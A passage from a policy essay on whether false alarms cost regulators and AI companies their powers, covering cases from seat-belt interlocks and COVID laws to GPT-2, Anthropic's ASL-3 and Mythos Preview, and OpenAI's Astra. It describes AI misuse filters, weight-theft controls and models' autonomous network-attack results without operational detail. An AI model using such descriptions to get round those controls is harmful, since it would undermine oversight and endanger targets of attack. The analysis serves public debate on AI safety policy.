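Nobody knows how much harm resulted from the FTC's loss of power over children's advertising. When childhood obesity became a public concern in the 2000s, some people again proposed banning advertisements for sugary and fatty foods, but the FTC could no longer ban them on grounds of unfairness. However, the 1978 rule never took effect, so there is no evidence that it would have improved children's teeth or weight.

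### The workplace ergonomics rule

Lifting, typing and other repeated movements injure many workers' backs, wrists and shoulders. In November 2000 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, issued a rule requiring employers to act on such injuries. The agency estimated that these injuries made up perhaps a third of employers' costs under state compensation schemes. In *Ergonomics in the Workplace*, a report for Congress, Rappaport (2002) cautioned that scientists did not fully understand the problem and that any comprehensive rule would probably be complex and expensive. According to Relias Media's *In a flash, Congress kills ergo legislation, ending decade of OSHA action*, a National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 2001 that evidence linked work to some of these injuries and that changes at work could help.

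In 2000, before OSHA had finished the rule, lawmakers put language in a spending bill to stop it, and President Clinton promised a veto. The rule took effect on 16 January 2001, four days before George W. Bush became president. In March the Senate voted 56 to 44 and the House 223 to 206 to repeal it. ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, described a fight between the unions and a coalition of 51 trade groups. Bush signed the repeal on 20 March, saying the rule would have cost employers "billions of dollars".

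Congress used the Congressional Review Act of 1996 for the first time. The Act gives it a fast procedure for cancelling almost any new federal regulation. *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking* (Rosenberg, 2004) assessed the Act after this first use. Once Congress has cancelled a rule, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later law allows it. The Act does not define the phrase, so an agency that tries again could spend years on a rule that a court then throws out.

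According to the Congressional Record, supporters of the repeal told the House that it would not stop the labour secretary, Elaine Chao, from returning to the subject, and that she intended to, possibly with a new rule. No new rule followed, and OSHA has since relied on voluntary guidelines and on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of serious hazards.

Politics may explain OSHA's failure to issue a new ergonomics rule better than the legal bar does. In August 2025 a federal appeals court read "substantially the same" narrowly in a telecommunications case. An analysis on Mondaq, a legal news service, suggested that OSHA could now write a materially different ergonomics rule. If that reading is right, the agency may have been legally able to act all along but reluctant to fight the same opponents again.

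### Health officers' powers after COVID-19

The largest recent loss of powers came after state and local officials closed businesses and schools, required masks and restricted gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Between January 2021 and May 2022, state legislators introduced 1,531 bills to change emergency health powers, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) at Temple University. They enacted 191, seven of them over a governor's veto. Sixty-five laws in 25 states limited emergency authority, while 17 laws in 12 states strengthened public health powers.

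More laws have followed. NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026) reported in June that more than half the states had changed these powers and that at least 15 laws in 11 states restricted the declaration of health emergencies. The figure for all changes includes some that did not weaken anything, so it is a poor measure of how much power officials have lost. The details are more useful:

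| State | Power that officials lost |
|---|---|
| **Florida** | Local emergency orders expire after seven days unless the local governing body extends them, and may last no longer than 42 days |
| **Kansas** | The governor may not close businesses in a health emergency, and local health officers may not limit gatherings |
| **Montana** | Local boards may not use emergency orders to quarantine people who have been exposed but are not yet ill |
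| **North Dakota** | The state health officer may not require masks |
| **Ohio** | Legislators alone may cancel a state health order meant to control an infectious disease |
| **Utah** | Health departments may not issue broad orders such as stay-at-home orders or bans on gatherings |

Most of these descriptions come from the Network for Public Health Law's *Public Health Authority*, a page by a group that campaigns against such laws. *Policy Trends Shaping Infectious Disease Prevention in 2026*, by the association of state health officials (ASTHO), adds that when one level of government loses a power, other levels may keep it. In Kansas, for example, the state health secretary can still order people into isolation or quarantine. Utah's ban is unusually strict. Under the Utah Code's *Order of constraint prohibited* (2026), health departments may not issue a broad order "under any circumstance",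 which would include an epidemic far deadlier than COVID-19.

Some evidence suggests that the loss of authority changed what people did. In 2021 Indiana's legislature let county commissioners review health orders. David Welsh, a rural health officer there, said in an article republished by Truthout that people immediately stopped calling him about COVID violations, "like turning off a light switch". *Engaging Community-Based Organizations to Address Barriers in Public Health Programs* reports that St. Clair County, Missouri, halted its investigation of a different virus in a daycare centre after a judge ruled that local health orders violated the state constitution. In Missouri a court removed the authority, not the legislature, but the case shows how a fight over one disease can disrupt the response to another.

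Utah's measles outbreak, which began in June 2025, is the fullest test so far. KFF Health News reported that health officials there "tread lightly" after the COVID backlash. David Heaton, a spokesman for the southwestern health district, said the district gives advice and focuses on "personal responsibility" instead of enforcing containment measures. Melanie Crossland, an epidemiologist in Salt Lake County, said that tailoring the response to each school had avoided the hostility of the COVID years. She said staff would no longer exhaust themselves when they could expect no help from the legislature.

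Other causes probably contributed more to the outbreak than the new laws did. Fewer than 80 percent of kindergarten children in southwestern Utah were adequately vaccinated, below the roughly 95 percent needed to stop measles. The district also lost its community health workers when the Trump administration took back more than $12 billion in public health grants. Measles control depends mostly on isolating patients and keeping their contacts at home, and Utah's ban on broad orders still allows orders against individuals.

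Persuasion also had some success. *Utah marks a year of battling measles* (Shastri, 2026) describes a rural district with 74 cases that kept unvaccinated pupils out of school, told sick people to isolate and appealed to residents to care for their neighbours. Officials said more people came to be vaccinated, and they judged their own response a success. By 3 November 2026, the Utah Department of Health and Human Services' *Measles outbreak* page showed 725 cases, only one of them from the previous three weeks.

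Measles is a mild test of how much the lost powers matter, because it has an excellent vaccine. The powers would matter much more against a new disease that has no vaccine and spreads before people feel ill. No such disease has appeared since the laws passed.

James Hodge, a professor of public health law at Arizona State University, told NPR that he was "fine with" more accountability for the most restrictive measures. Requiring elected officials to approve a long closure is easy to defend as a form of accountability, but it is much harder to defend a ban that applies regardless of the danger, because such a ban also rules out measures that the public would want.

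### Why being right gave regulators little protection

Of these six actions, only the swine flu programme and the saccharin ban were clearly false alarms. Congress did not take away any powers after the vaccinations, and the FDA turned out not to need the power over saccharin that Congress suspended.

The longest-lasting cuts to regulators' powers followed warnings about real dangers. Seat belts save lives, repetitive work injures people, and COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. But a real danger doesn't justify every measure against it. Health officials may have kept schools closed for too long, and OSHA may have written a clumsy rule on repetitive work. The FTC's case is harder to classify, because the dispute was about whether it is fair to advertise to small children, which no later discovery could settle.

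These episodes are mostly poor examples of the harm done by crying wolf. Drivers turned against the interlock because they disliked the device, not because the danger failed to appear, and they would have disliked it just as much if they had known exactly how many lives it would save. An AI regulator could lose its powers in the same way without ever raising a false alarm.

### Precautions that drew little lasting backlash

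These cases are famous because lawmakers reacted so strongly, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a burdensome precaution leads to a loss of power. Other precautions provoked much less backlash. Few officials were punished for wasteful spending on the Year 2000 bug, and the Council of Europe's Assembly did not try to weaken WHO after the 2009 pandemic.

Cyclamate is the best comparison to saccharin because the FDA banned it over the same kind of evidence. Its makers fought the ban for years, and in 1985 a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the evidence did not show cyclamate by itself to cause cancer. Yet Congress never overrode the FDA, and cyclamate is still illegal in American food. The most likely reason is that people who wanted sweet drinks without sugar could switch to saccharin when cyclamate was banned in 1969, but had no substitute when the FDA moved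 against saccharin in 1977. The comparison isn't perfect, because Americans had also become more hostile to regulation by then.

Agencies often recover. The 1980 act restricted the FTC's spending on a rule for funeral homes for three years, but the agency completed the rule, which took effect in 1984. In 2003 the FTC set up the national Do Not Call registry, which lets people refuse telemarketing calls, and the registry survived court challenges. NHTSA later required airbags. But the specific powers they lost have been much slower to return. Lawmakers had a strong reason to remove the interlock requirement, but few voters have asked for it back, and without a campaign to repeal the ban, it can last indefinitely.

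### What the punished actions had in common

Lawmakers may have been more likely to remove a power when the measure it allowed burdened people every day, when organised groups stood to lose from it, when people could not avoid it, and when lawmakers had never specifically agreed to it.

| Action | Daily burden on the public | Organised opponents | Way to avoid it | Lawmakers' prior consent | Power lost |
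|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seat-belt interlock** | Heavy | Few | None in a new car | General authority only | Yes |
| **Saccharin ban** | Expected, but the ban never took effect | Makers of diet food and drink | No other sweetener | General rule only | Yes |
| **Children's advertising rule** | None, as it never took effect | Broadcasters, advertisers, food and toy makers | None | General authority only | Yes |
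| **Ergonomics rule** | Little, as it lasted nine weeks | 51 trade groups | None | Congress had tried to block it | Yes |
| **COVID-19 restrictions** | Heavy | Businesses and a "medical freedom" movement | Little | General emergency powers | Yes, in many states |
| **1976 vaccination** | One injection | Few | People could decline | Congress paid for it | No |
| **Cyclamate ban** | Little | Its makers | Saccharin | General rule only | No |

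Lawmakers seem to respond either to a large public that feels a rule's burden every day or to a small group that expects to pay for it. Ordinary drivers defeated the interlock by writing letters, without needing an organised group. The FTC and OSHA lost powers before most people had noticed their rules, because well-organised industries acted first.

The lack of an alternative is the only feature that separates all five punished actions from the other two. Prior consent separates them less well, because saccharin and cyclamate fell under the same general rule but had opposite outcomes. But seven cases are very few for comparing four features, and anyone who fills in such a table already knows the outcomes. The lack of an alternative is also not enough to cause a backlash. From 2006 to 2025, most passengers at American airports had to take off their shoes at security, and Congress did not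 punish the agency responsible. A better test would start with a list of expensive regulations, chosen without regard to how people reacted, and count how many led lawmakers to take a power away from the regulator.

Rules for AI developers would probably resemble the ergonomics rule more than the interlock, because they would fall directly on a few rich companies that can organise quickly, while most of the public would notice little. The Congressional Review Act also covers new federal rules on AI. If an agency finished such a rule in the last months of a presidency, the next Congress could cancel it within weeks. The agency could not then issue a rule that was "substantially the same", even if the evidence of danger had grown much stronger.

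## AI safety triggers that have fired and what followed

Companies rather than regulators have operated nearly all the AI safety triggers that have fired so far. Lawmakers did not grant these triggers, so they cannot simply withdraw them as they withdrew the power to require an interlock. If backlash weakens a company's triggers, the effect should show in how the company responds to the next warning.

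### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, years before anyone wrote an if-then commitment for AI, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a paragraph in fairly convincing prose. It released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. No rule required this, though OpenAI's charter said the company expected safety concerns to reduce what it published. OpenAI based its fear mostly on the quality of the text, rather than on a test of whether the model would help a propagandist.

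OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The company had no product to sell, so it lost little by waiting, but outside researchers could not examine the full model for nine months. The delay would not have stopped a determined propagandist. In August two graduate students built their own version with about $50,000 worth of computing. Researchers at Cornell found that readers gave the full model's fake articles an average of 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

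Newspapers ran stories about OpenAI's GPT-2 as an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. The alarm looks false for GPT-2 itself. But Bengio and colleagues report that criminals now use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, so OpenAI was right about the kind of harm but several years early.

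The ridicule did not make OpenAI more open. In 2020 it offered its next model, GPT-3, only through a paid service that it could monitor, and it did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025. Its reasons for the paid service included both controlling misuse and earning revenue, so the decision is weak evidence of how seriously the company still took the danger. The later careers of Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Jack Clark, who helped plan the model's release, are stronger evidence. Both went on to co-found Anthropic, which in 2026 held back a model of its own and faced the same accusation.

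### The biology precautions of 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 under a written rule, which applied because the company could not show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. According to *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but acknowledged that models in the near future might need more protection and began building the safeguards. In May 2025 it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older standard.

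The safeguards included filters that scan requests and answers and block a narrow class of weapons advice. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. Two people must approve access to the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit means a thief would need a long time to copy them out and would be easier to catch. The filters added what Anthropic called "moderate" computing costs and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The safeguards also took up staff time, which Karnofsky later complained about.

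Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The 2026 laboratory trial, in which language models did not visibly help novices, was too small to justify that conclusion, and by then the company was selling more capable models. Anthropic kept the safeguards, which had also become less of a nuisance. In September 2025, the company said its filters wrongly flagged harmless content half as often as they had when Opus 4 was released.

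As news of the activation leaked in May 2025, the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accused Anthropic of retreating from its promises. The loudest critics at the time did not think the company had overreacted.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Under its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat, and it needs stronger safeguards before release. In July 2025 OpenAI applied this rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could give such help and was acting as a precaution. It added monitors that check conversations about biology and a process for banning people who seek dangerous advice.

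The 2026 trial tested the language models of that period, so it applies to this decision as much as to Anthropic's, and it leaves both in the grey zone. Bengio and colleagues count the two releases among several in 2025 that came with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out danger.

OpenAI's rating attracted far less attention than GPT-2 had, probably because customers still got the product. Only people who asked about a narrow part of biology were likely to notice the filters.

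OpenAI kept using the rule despite an apparent false alarm over biology. It treated GPT-5 as High in biology in August 2025 and a coding model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, again without firm proof. In August 2026, it slowed development of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the level above High.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic did not present this decision as the result of crossing a threshold in the RSP. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that a primary motive was the company's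 own tests, which had shown that the model could find a flaw in a program, turn it into a working means of attack, and combine several of these into a complete break-in.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos Preview and reported that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks and do work that would take human professionals days. AISI called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

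Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model and offered up to $100 million in free use to the organisations in Glasswing, while everybody else had to wait. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) described companies and governments around the world clamouring for access to Mythos and its OpenAI rival. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to both, found 75 bugs in its own products, compared with the usual 5 to 10 a month.

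Many security experts did not believe the alarm. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a forum post on the dispute, notes that Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, called the announcement a marketing stunt. The post says the most important question was whether older models could do much the same things, because if they could, Anthropic had little reason to restrict Mythos. Newport collected evidence that they could. Researchers had given small, cheap models the flaws Anthropic advertised, and the models reproduced much of the same analysis. But those researchers already knew where to look, which made the task easier than searching a large program for a flaw nobody had noticed.

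Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence published in June, distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it, two abilities that both sides had tended to conflate. The review supports Anthropic on exploitation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal because they relied on results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models came close to full marks.

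The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Glasswing had also paid for an enormous search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

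Firefox offers some evidence on the other side. According to 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the browser's security fixes rose from 25 in January to about 65 a month in February and March, when its developers used an older Claude model with new software for directing the search. They made 423 in April with Mythos Preview. This rough comparison suggests that the new software and the new model both mattered, but it doesn't account for how hard the developers looked each month.

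On 9 June, nine weeks after the restriction began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had always presented the April restriction as a head start for defenders, so a later public release with safeguards was consistent with that purpose, although it could be taken as an admission that the restriction had been unnecessary. The head start was also losing value because OpenAI already had a model with comparable abilities.

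### Whether the April alarm was right

For months after April, the feared attacks did not come. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in late September that software makers had since issued repairs at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same on 3 November. At that point, people could reasonably have called the April alarm false.

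Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department among the recent targets. The rise the NCSC described had therefore begun before its officials said they could not see one. Victims take time to notice and report attacks, so a count made early in a wave is likely to be too low.

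The attacks support the general warning more than they support Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Attackers mostly combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They exploited familiar weaknesses such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections, and the NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Anthropic's restriction could not have kept cheap open models from attackers, and Glasswing's software repairs would not have helped an organisation that left its keys exposed.

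As in other cases of the prevention paradox, nobody can count the attacks that Glasswing may have prevented, because they would have exploited flaws its members have since repaired. The summer could have been quiet because the repairs worked, because attackers were slow to adopt the new tools, or because Mythos Preview was never as dangerous as Anthropic thought.

The test results that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 1 December are better evidence about what the models can do. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder simulation, with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent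 five months building the harder simulation with a security company, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | None | – | – |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve the test before 2027. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and put no human defenders on the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than it intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. Even so, the models did original security research, which the institute had not seen before in its simulations. The institute regards the results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

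These results strongly support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra. The August slowdown began as a precaution, before it was clear whether Astra had the ability, and within four months tests by both OpenAI and the government had confirmed that it did. The results support Anthropic's April alarm less directly, because they concern other models, but they do show that Anthropic was right about the direction of AI progress and, if anything, underestimated its speed. It remains unknown whether Mythos Preview would have caused serious damage if it had been generally released in April.

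### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. It was also holding back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait at least 14 days before using that model for research on making later ones more capable.

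No if-then commitment required any of this. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, and Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. His evidence was about the pace of progress. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. METR, which had evaluators embedded at Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

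Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 percent that day, though one day's price can't show what investors thought of the delay.

Most of the criticism came from people who wanted Anthropic to slow down more. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compared the company to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. A reader replying to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished one round of training and needed its computers for the next stage. Another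 answered that an employee would probably expose a fake after such a public statement. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the delay was real.

In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so most of what it learns in those weeks will go into the next model anyway.

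The 14-day wait looks more useful. If companies applied it to every new AI model while AI research was becoming automated, the group expects it to delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same underlying model as the group, so their figure is not an independent check.

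These estimates depend on guesses about how AI research will speed itself up, and they measure only lost time. Amodei said the purpose was to improve security and alignment. If six weeks of work makes the weights much harder to steal, the pause could be worthwhile even if it postpones nothing. But Anthropic has not published a standard for judging whether the work has succeeded, so outsiders won't be able to check whether training resumes because the model is safer or because six weeks have passed.

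The reception is also a first, limited test of Karnofsky's forecast that a company pausing alone without proof would look alarmist. Amodei's critics mostly did not call the delay alarmist. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI wanted to slow down as well, and its leaders proposed that day that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. But a six-week delay to one stage of the work is much milder than the pause Karnofsky had in mind, and it came when politicians were already worried. In February it was not obvious that a company could slow down even a little without being laughed at, and the delay shows that it can.

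### How responsiveness changed

Put in order, the responses became more expensive.

| Trigger | Rule behind it | Evidence at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2, 2019** | None | Convincing text | Full model withheld for nine months |
| **ASL-3, May 2025** | RSP | Danger not ruled out | Filters and tighter security |
| **"High" in biology, July 2025** | Preparedness Framework | Danger not ruled out | Filters and monitoring |
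| **Mythos Preview, April 2026** | None cited | Complete attacks in tests | No general sale |
| **Astra, August 2026** | Preparedness Framework | Danger not ruled out, then confirmed | Slower development |
| **Anthropic's next model, November 2026** | None requiring a pause | Faster progress, no incident | Training postponed, releases held back |

OpenAI withheld a free research model in 2019, and by 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing down work that their revenue depends on. This record suggests that the companies have become more responsive to safety triggers. The main exception is Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general sale nine weeks after refusing to do so for a similar model.

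Growing capability explains most of the rise. A company would respond more strongly to a model that breaks into a well-defended network than to one that writes plausible news stories, even if its willingness to act on any given evidence had stayed the same. A modest effect of backlash is therefore hard to rule out. Perhaps Anthropic would have delayed training by three months if nobody had mocked the Mythos announcement. Testing this would require two warnings of similar strength, one before a backlash and one after, and these cases include no such pair. The closest pair comes from OpenAI, which added filters in 2025 and slowed development in 2026 after being unable to rule out danger each time, but the second case concerned a higher threshold.

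Competition also weakens companies' responses to AI risk, most clearly in their written rules. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. Anthropic cited its rivals as the reason for dropping its promise to pause. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing everyone together. Competition also explains the timing of Fable 5 at least as well as backlash does, since a restriction achieves less once a rival sells something comparable.

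Politics probably made the November decisions easier. A year earlier, the White House's AI adviser had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. By autumn 2026, the White House had published an accord on superintelligence that, according to Amodei, advocated embedded evaluators across the industry. Geo News reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on the day of the announcement that the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI. A company that slows down in this climate risks less ridicule than it would have in 2025.

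Accusations of hype do not seem to have made the next response smaller or later, as they should have if backlash were the main influence. After GPT-2, OpenAI kept its next models closed. After Mythos, Anthropic called for the whole industry to slow down and then delayed its own training. Amodei wrote in September that the company had kept warning about risks even when this got it accused of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. He has an interest in saying so, but what Anthropic did afterwards is consistent with his claim.

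The backlash in these cases was mild, however. Critics wrote scornful posts, but no legislature punished either company for caution, and customers do not seem to have left in large numbers. No AI safeguard has yet inconvenienced millions of people every day, as the seat-belt interlock did. The table also includes only triggers that fired, so it would omit any case in which fear of ridicule led an assessor to decide that a model was just below a threshold.

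Criticism from people who want stronger action may push companies to do more next time. But if the people who care most about safety respond to Anthropic's six-week delay with contempt, its leaders may conclude that small steps are not worth announcing. Some indication will come in January, when the company has to decide whether its security and alignment have improved enough to start training or to extend the delay while its rivals carry on.

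## Designing thresholds and responses that can survive a false alarm

Anthropic's training delay has an end date but no published standard for what must improve before training resumes, though the company could have written one in advance. Better rules can make false alarms less disruptive, shorter and easier to defend, though they can't prevent them. European aviation regulators learned this in April 2010, when they closed most of the continent's airspace under a crude rule and replaced that rule within a week.

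### How a week without flights changed the ash rule

On 14 April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began to throw fine ash into winds blowing towards Europe. Volcanic ash can melt inside a jet engine and stop it. A British Airways jumbo jet lost all four engines in an ash cloud near Java in 1982, and a KLM jet lost all four over Alaska in 1989. Both crews restarted their engines and landed. The international guidance in force in 2010 told pilots to avoid ash altogether, and engine makers had never agreed on a safe amount.

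That rule is easy to follow when a plume is narrow enough for airliners to fly around. In 2010 the ash spread thinly over some of the busiest airspace in the world, so avoiding it meant closing nearly all of it. Airlines cancelled more than 100,000 flights in about a week, and some 10 million passengers could not travel as planned. IATA, the airlines' trade body, estimated the lost revenue at $1.7 billion.

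KLM, Lufthansa and British Airways ran test flights without passengers, reported no damage, and complained angrily that governments were relying on computer forecasts instead of measurements. On 19 April European transport ministers agreed to replace the blanket closure with zones. A day later Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, after talks with engine makers, allowed flights wherever the forecast was below 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre, roughly ten times the level at the edge of the old no-fly area. Airlines that flew through the thinner ash had to assess the risk themselves and inspect their aircraft before and after each flight. In May the authority added a band of 2 to 4 milligrams, in which aircraft could fly for a limited time if the engine maker supported it.

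In May 2011 a larger Icelandic eruption, at Grímsvötn, led to only about 900 flight cancellations in three days. The new limits were part of the reason, but the eruption was also shorter and its ash coarser, so more of it fell out of the air early.

The backlash quickly improved the trigger, but it had advantages that AI companies can't count on. Engineers can measure ash and take an engine apart after a test flight, but there is no equivalent test for a biological attack. The airlines also needed a working rule before they could fly again, so their anger pushed regulators towards a better one. WHO's critics had no such need, and a committee that reviewed the health regulations for WHO in 2016 thought that accusations of overreaction to swine flu had probably hindered the reforms that Fineberg's committee recommended in 2011.

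The airlines were also partly wrong. Finnish fighter jets that flew on 15 April came back with melted ash in their engines, and a 2011 study by Gislason and colleagues found that the early ash was unusually sharp and could have damaged aircraft. Still, the first response was too broad. Regulators and engine makers could have worked out graded limits years earlier, when no shutdown was costing airlines hundreds of millions of dollars a day.

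### Judging capability and likely harm separately

The old ash rule applied regardless of how much ash there was, and the criteria for WHO's Phase 6 did not include how ill the virus made people. AI companies can make a similar mistake if they assume that a finding about what a model can do also shows how much damage will follow.

Karnofsky suggests reserving thresholds for abilities that bring a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, after allowing for the defences people would build in response. A model that is very good at fraud might not meet this threshold, because banks would improve their detection after the first incidents, whereas a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe in the first incident.

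A company could publish one rating for what a model can do and another for the harm people would probably do with it, given who has access, what defences exist and whether the same help is available elsewhere. Companies already care about the last of these factors. According to *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), they often ask METR whether a test shows a new danger or only something people could already do with a search engine.

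Governments have since made a similar separation for pandemics. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) created a category called a "pandemic emergency". The disease must have done, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely across several countries, exceeding what their health systems can handle, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also need a rapid, coordinated international response. Under these criteria, WHO would have had to defend a judgement about hospitals as well as spread in June 2009. Its critics could not have said that severity played no part, though WHO could still have raised a false alarm, since a high risk is enough.

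Rating harm separately from capability has a drawback, because estimates of harm are much less reliable than tests of capability. A company that wants to avoid an expensive safeguard can nearly always find a reason to expect little harm. Companies should therefore use the harm rating to decide how strongly to respond, and publish the capability finding regardless of that rating.

### Alerts with more than one level

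The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel complained in 2015 that declaring a PHEIC was "a single binary decision", with no formal level of warning between an ordinary outbreak and a global emergency. It proposed an intermediate level that would bring in other countries, money and the expert committee sooner. Officials who worry about looking alarmist or offending the affected country might find such an alert easier to issue.

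The 2016 committee took up the idea and named it an International Public Health Alert. WHO would issue one for a threat that did not qualify as a PHEIC but still needed countries to act together, for example because the disease was new, the response was complicated or travel restrictions were possible. The committee also wanted a public manual setting out what each level of alert would trigger, including funding. It thought WHO could do this without changing the treaty.

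Discussions about an intermediate level were still going on four years later, according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020). In April 2024, a draft of the amendments contained an "early action alert" for events below a PHEIC, according to Ravelo's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer?* (2024). Six weeks later, governments adopted the amendments without the alert but kept the pandemic emergency, which the Director-General can declare only for an event that is already a PHEIC. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, according to Burci's *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (2026).

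Reformers had asked for an alert level below a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), but governments added one above it, the pandemic emergency. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, told Ravelo that by the time officials declare a pandemic emergency it is "almost too late to do anything about it". He preferred a series of alerts that started with a warning of a possible PHEIC and included an intermediate emergency. Some hoped this would spare WHO another accusation of crying wolf.

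The 2009 swine flu pandemic gives some reason to doubt that adding alert levels helps. WHO already had six phases, but they did little to protect it from backlash. The phases were based only on how far the virus had spread, and some of the most expensive responses, the advance vaccine contracts known as sleeping contracts, depended on a pandemic declaration. More levels help only if the responses also increase in steps, as they did in the volcanic ash zones.

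WHO can also vary its advice within a single level. During the 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gave groups of countries different recommendations based on the risk each faced. An AI company could do the same with customers, for instance by restricting anonymous users before it restricts a university laboratory.

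### Starting with measures that are cheap to undo

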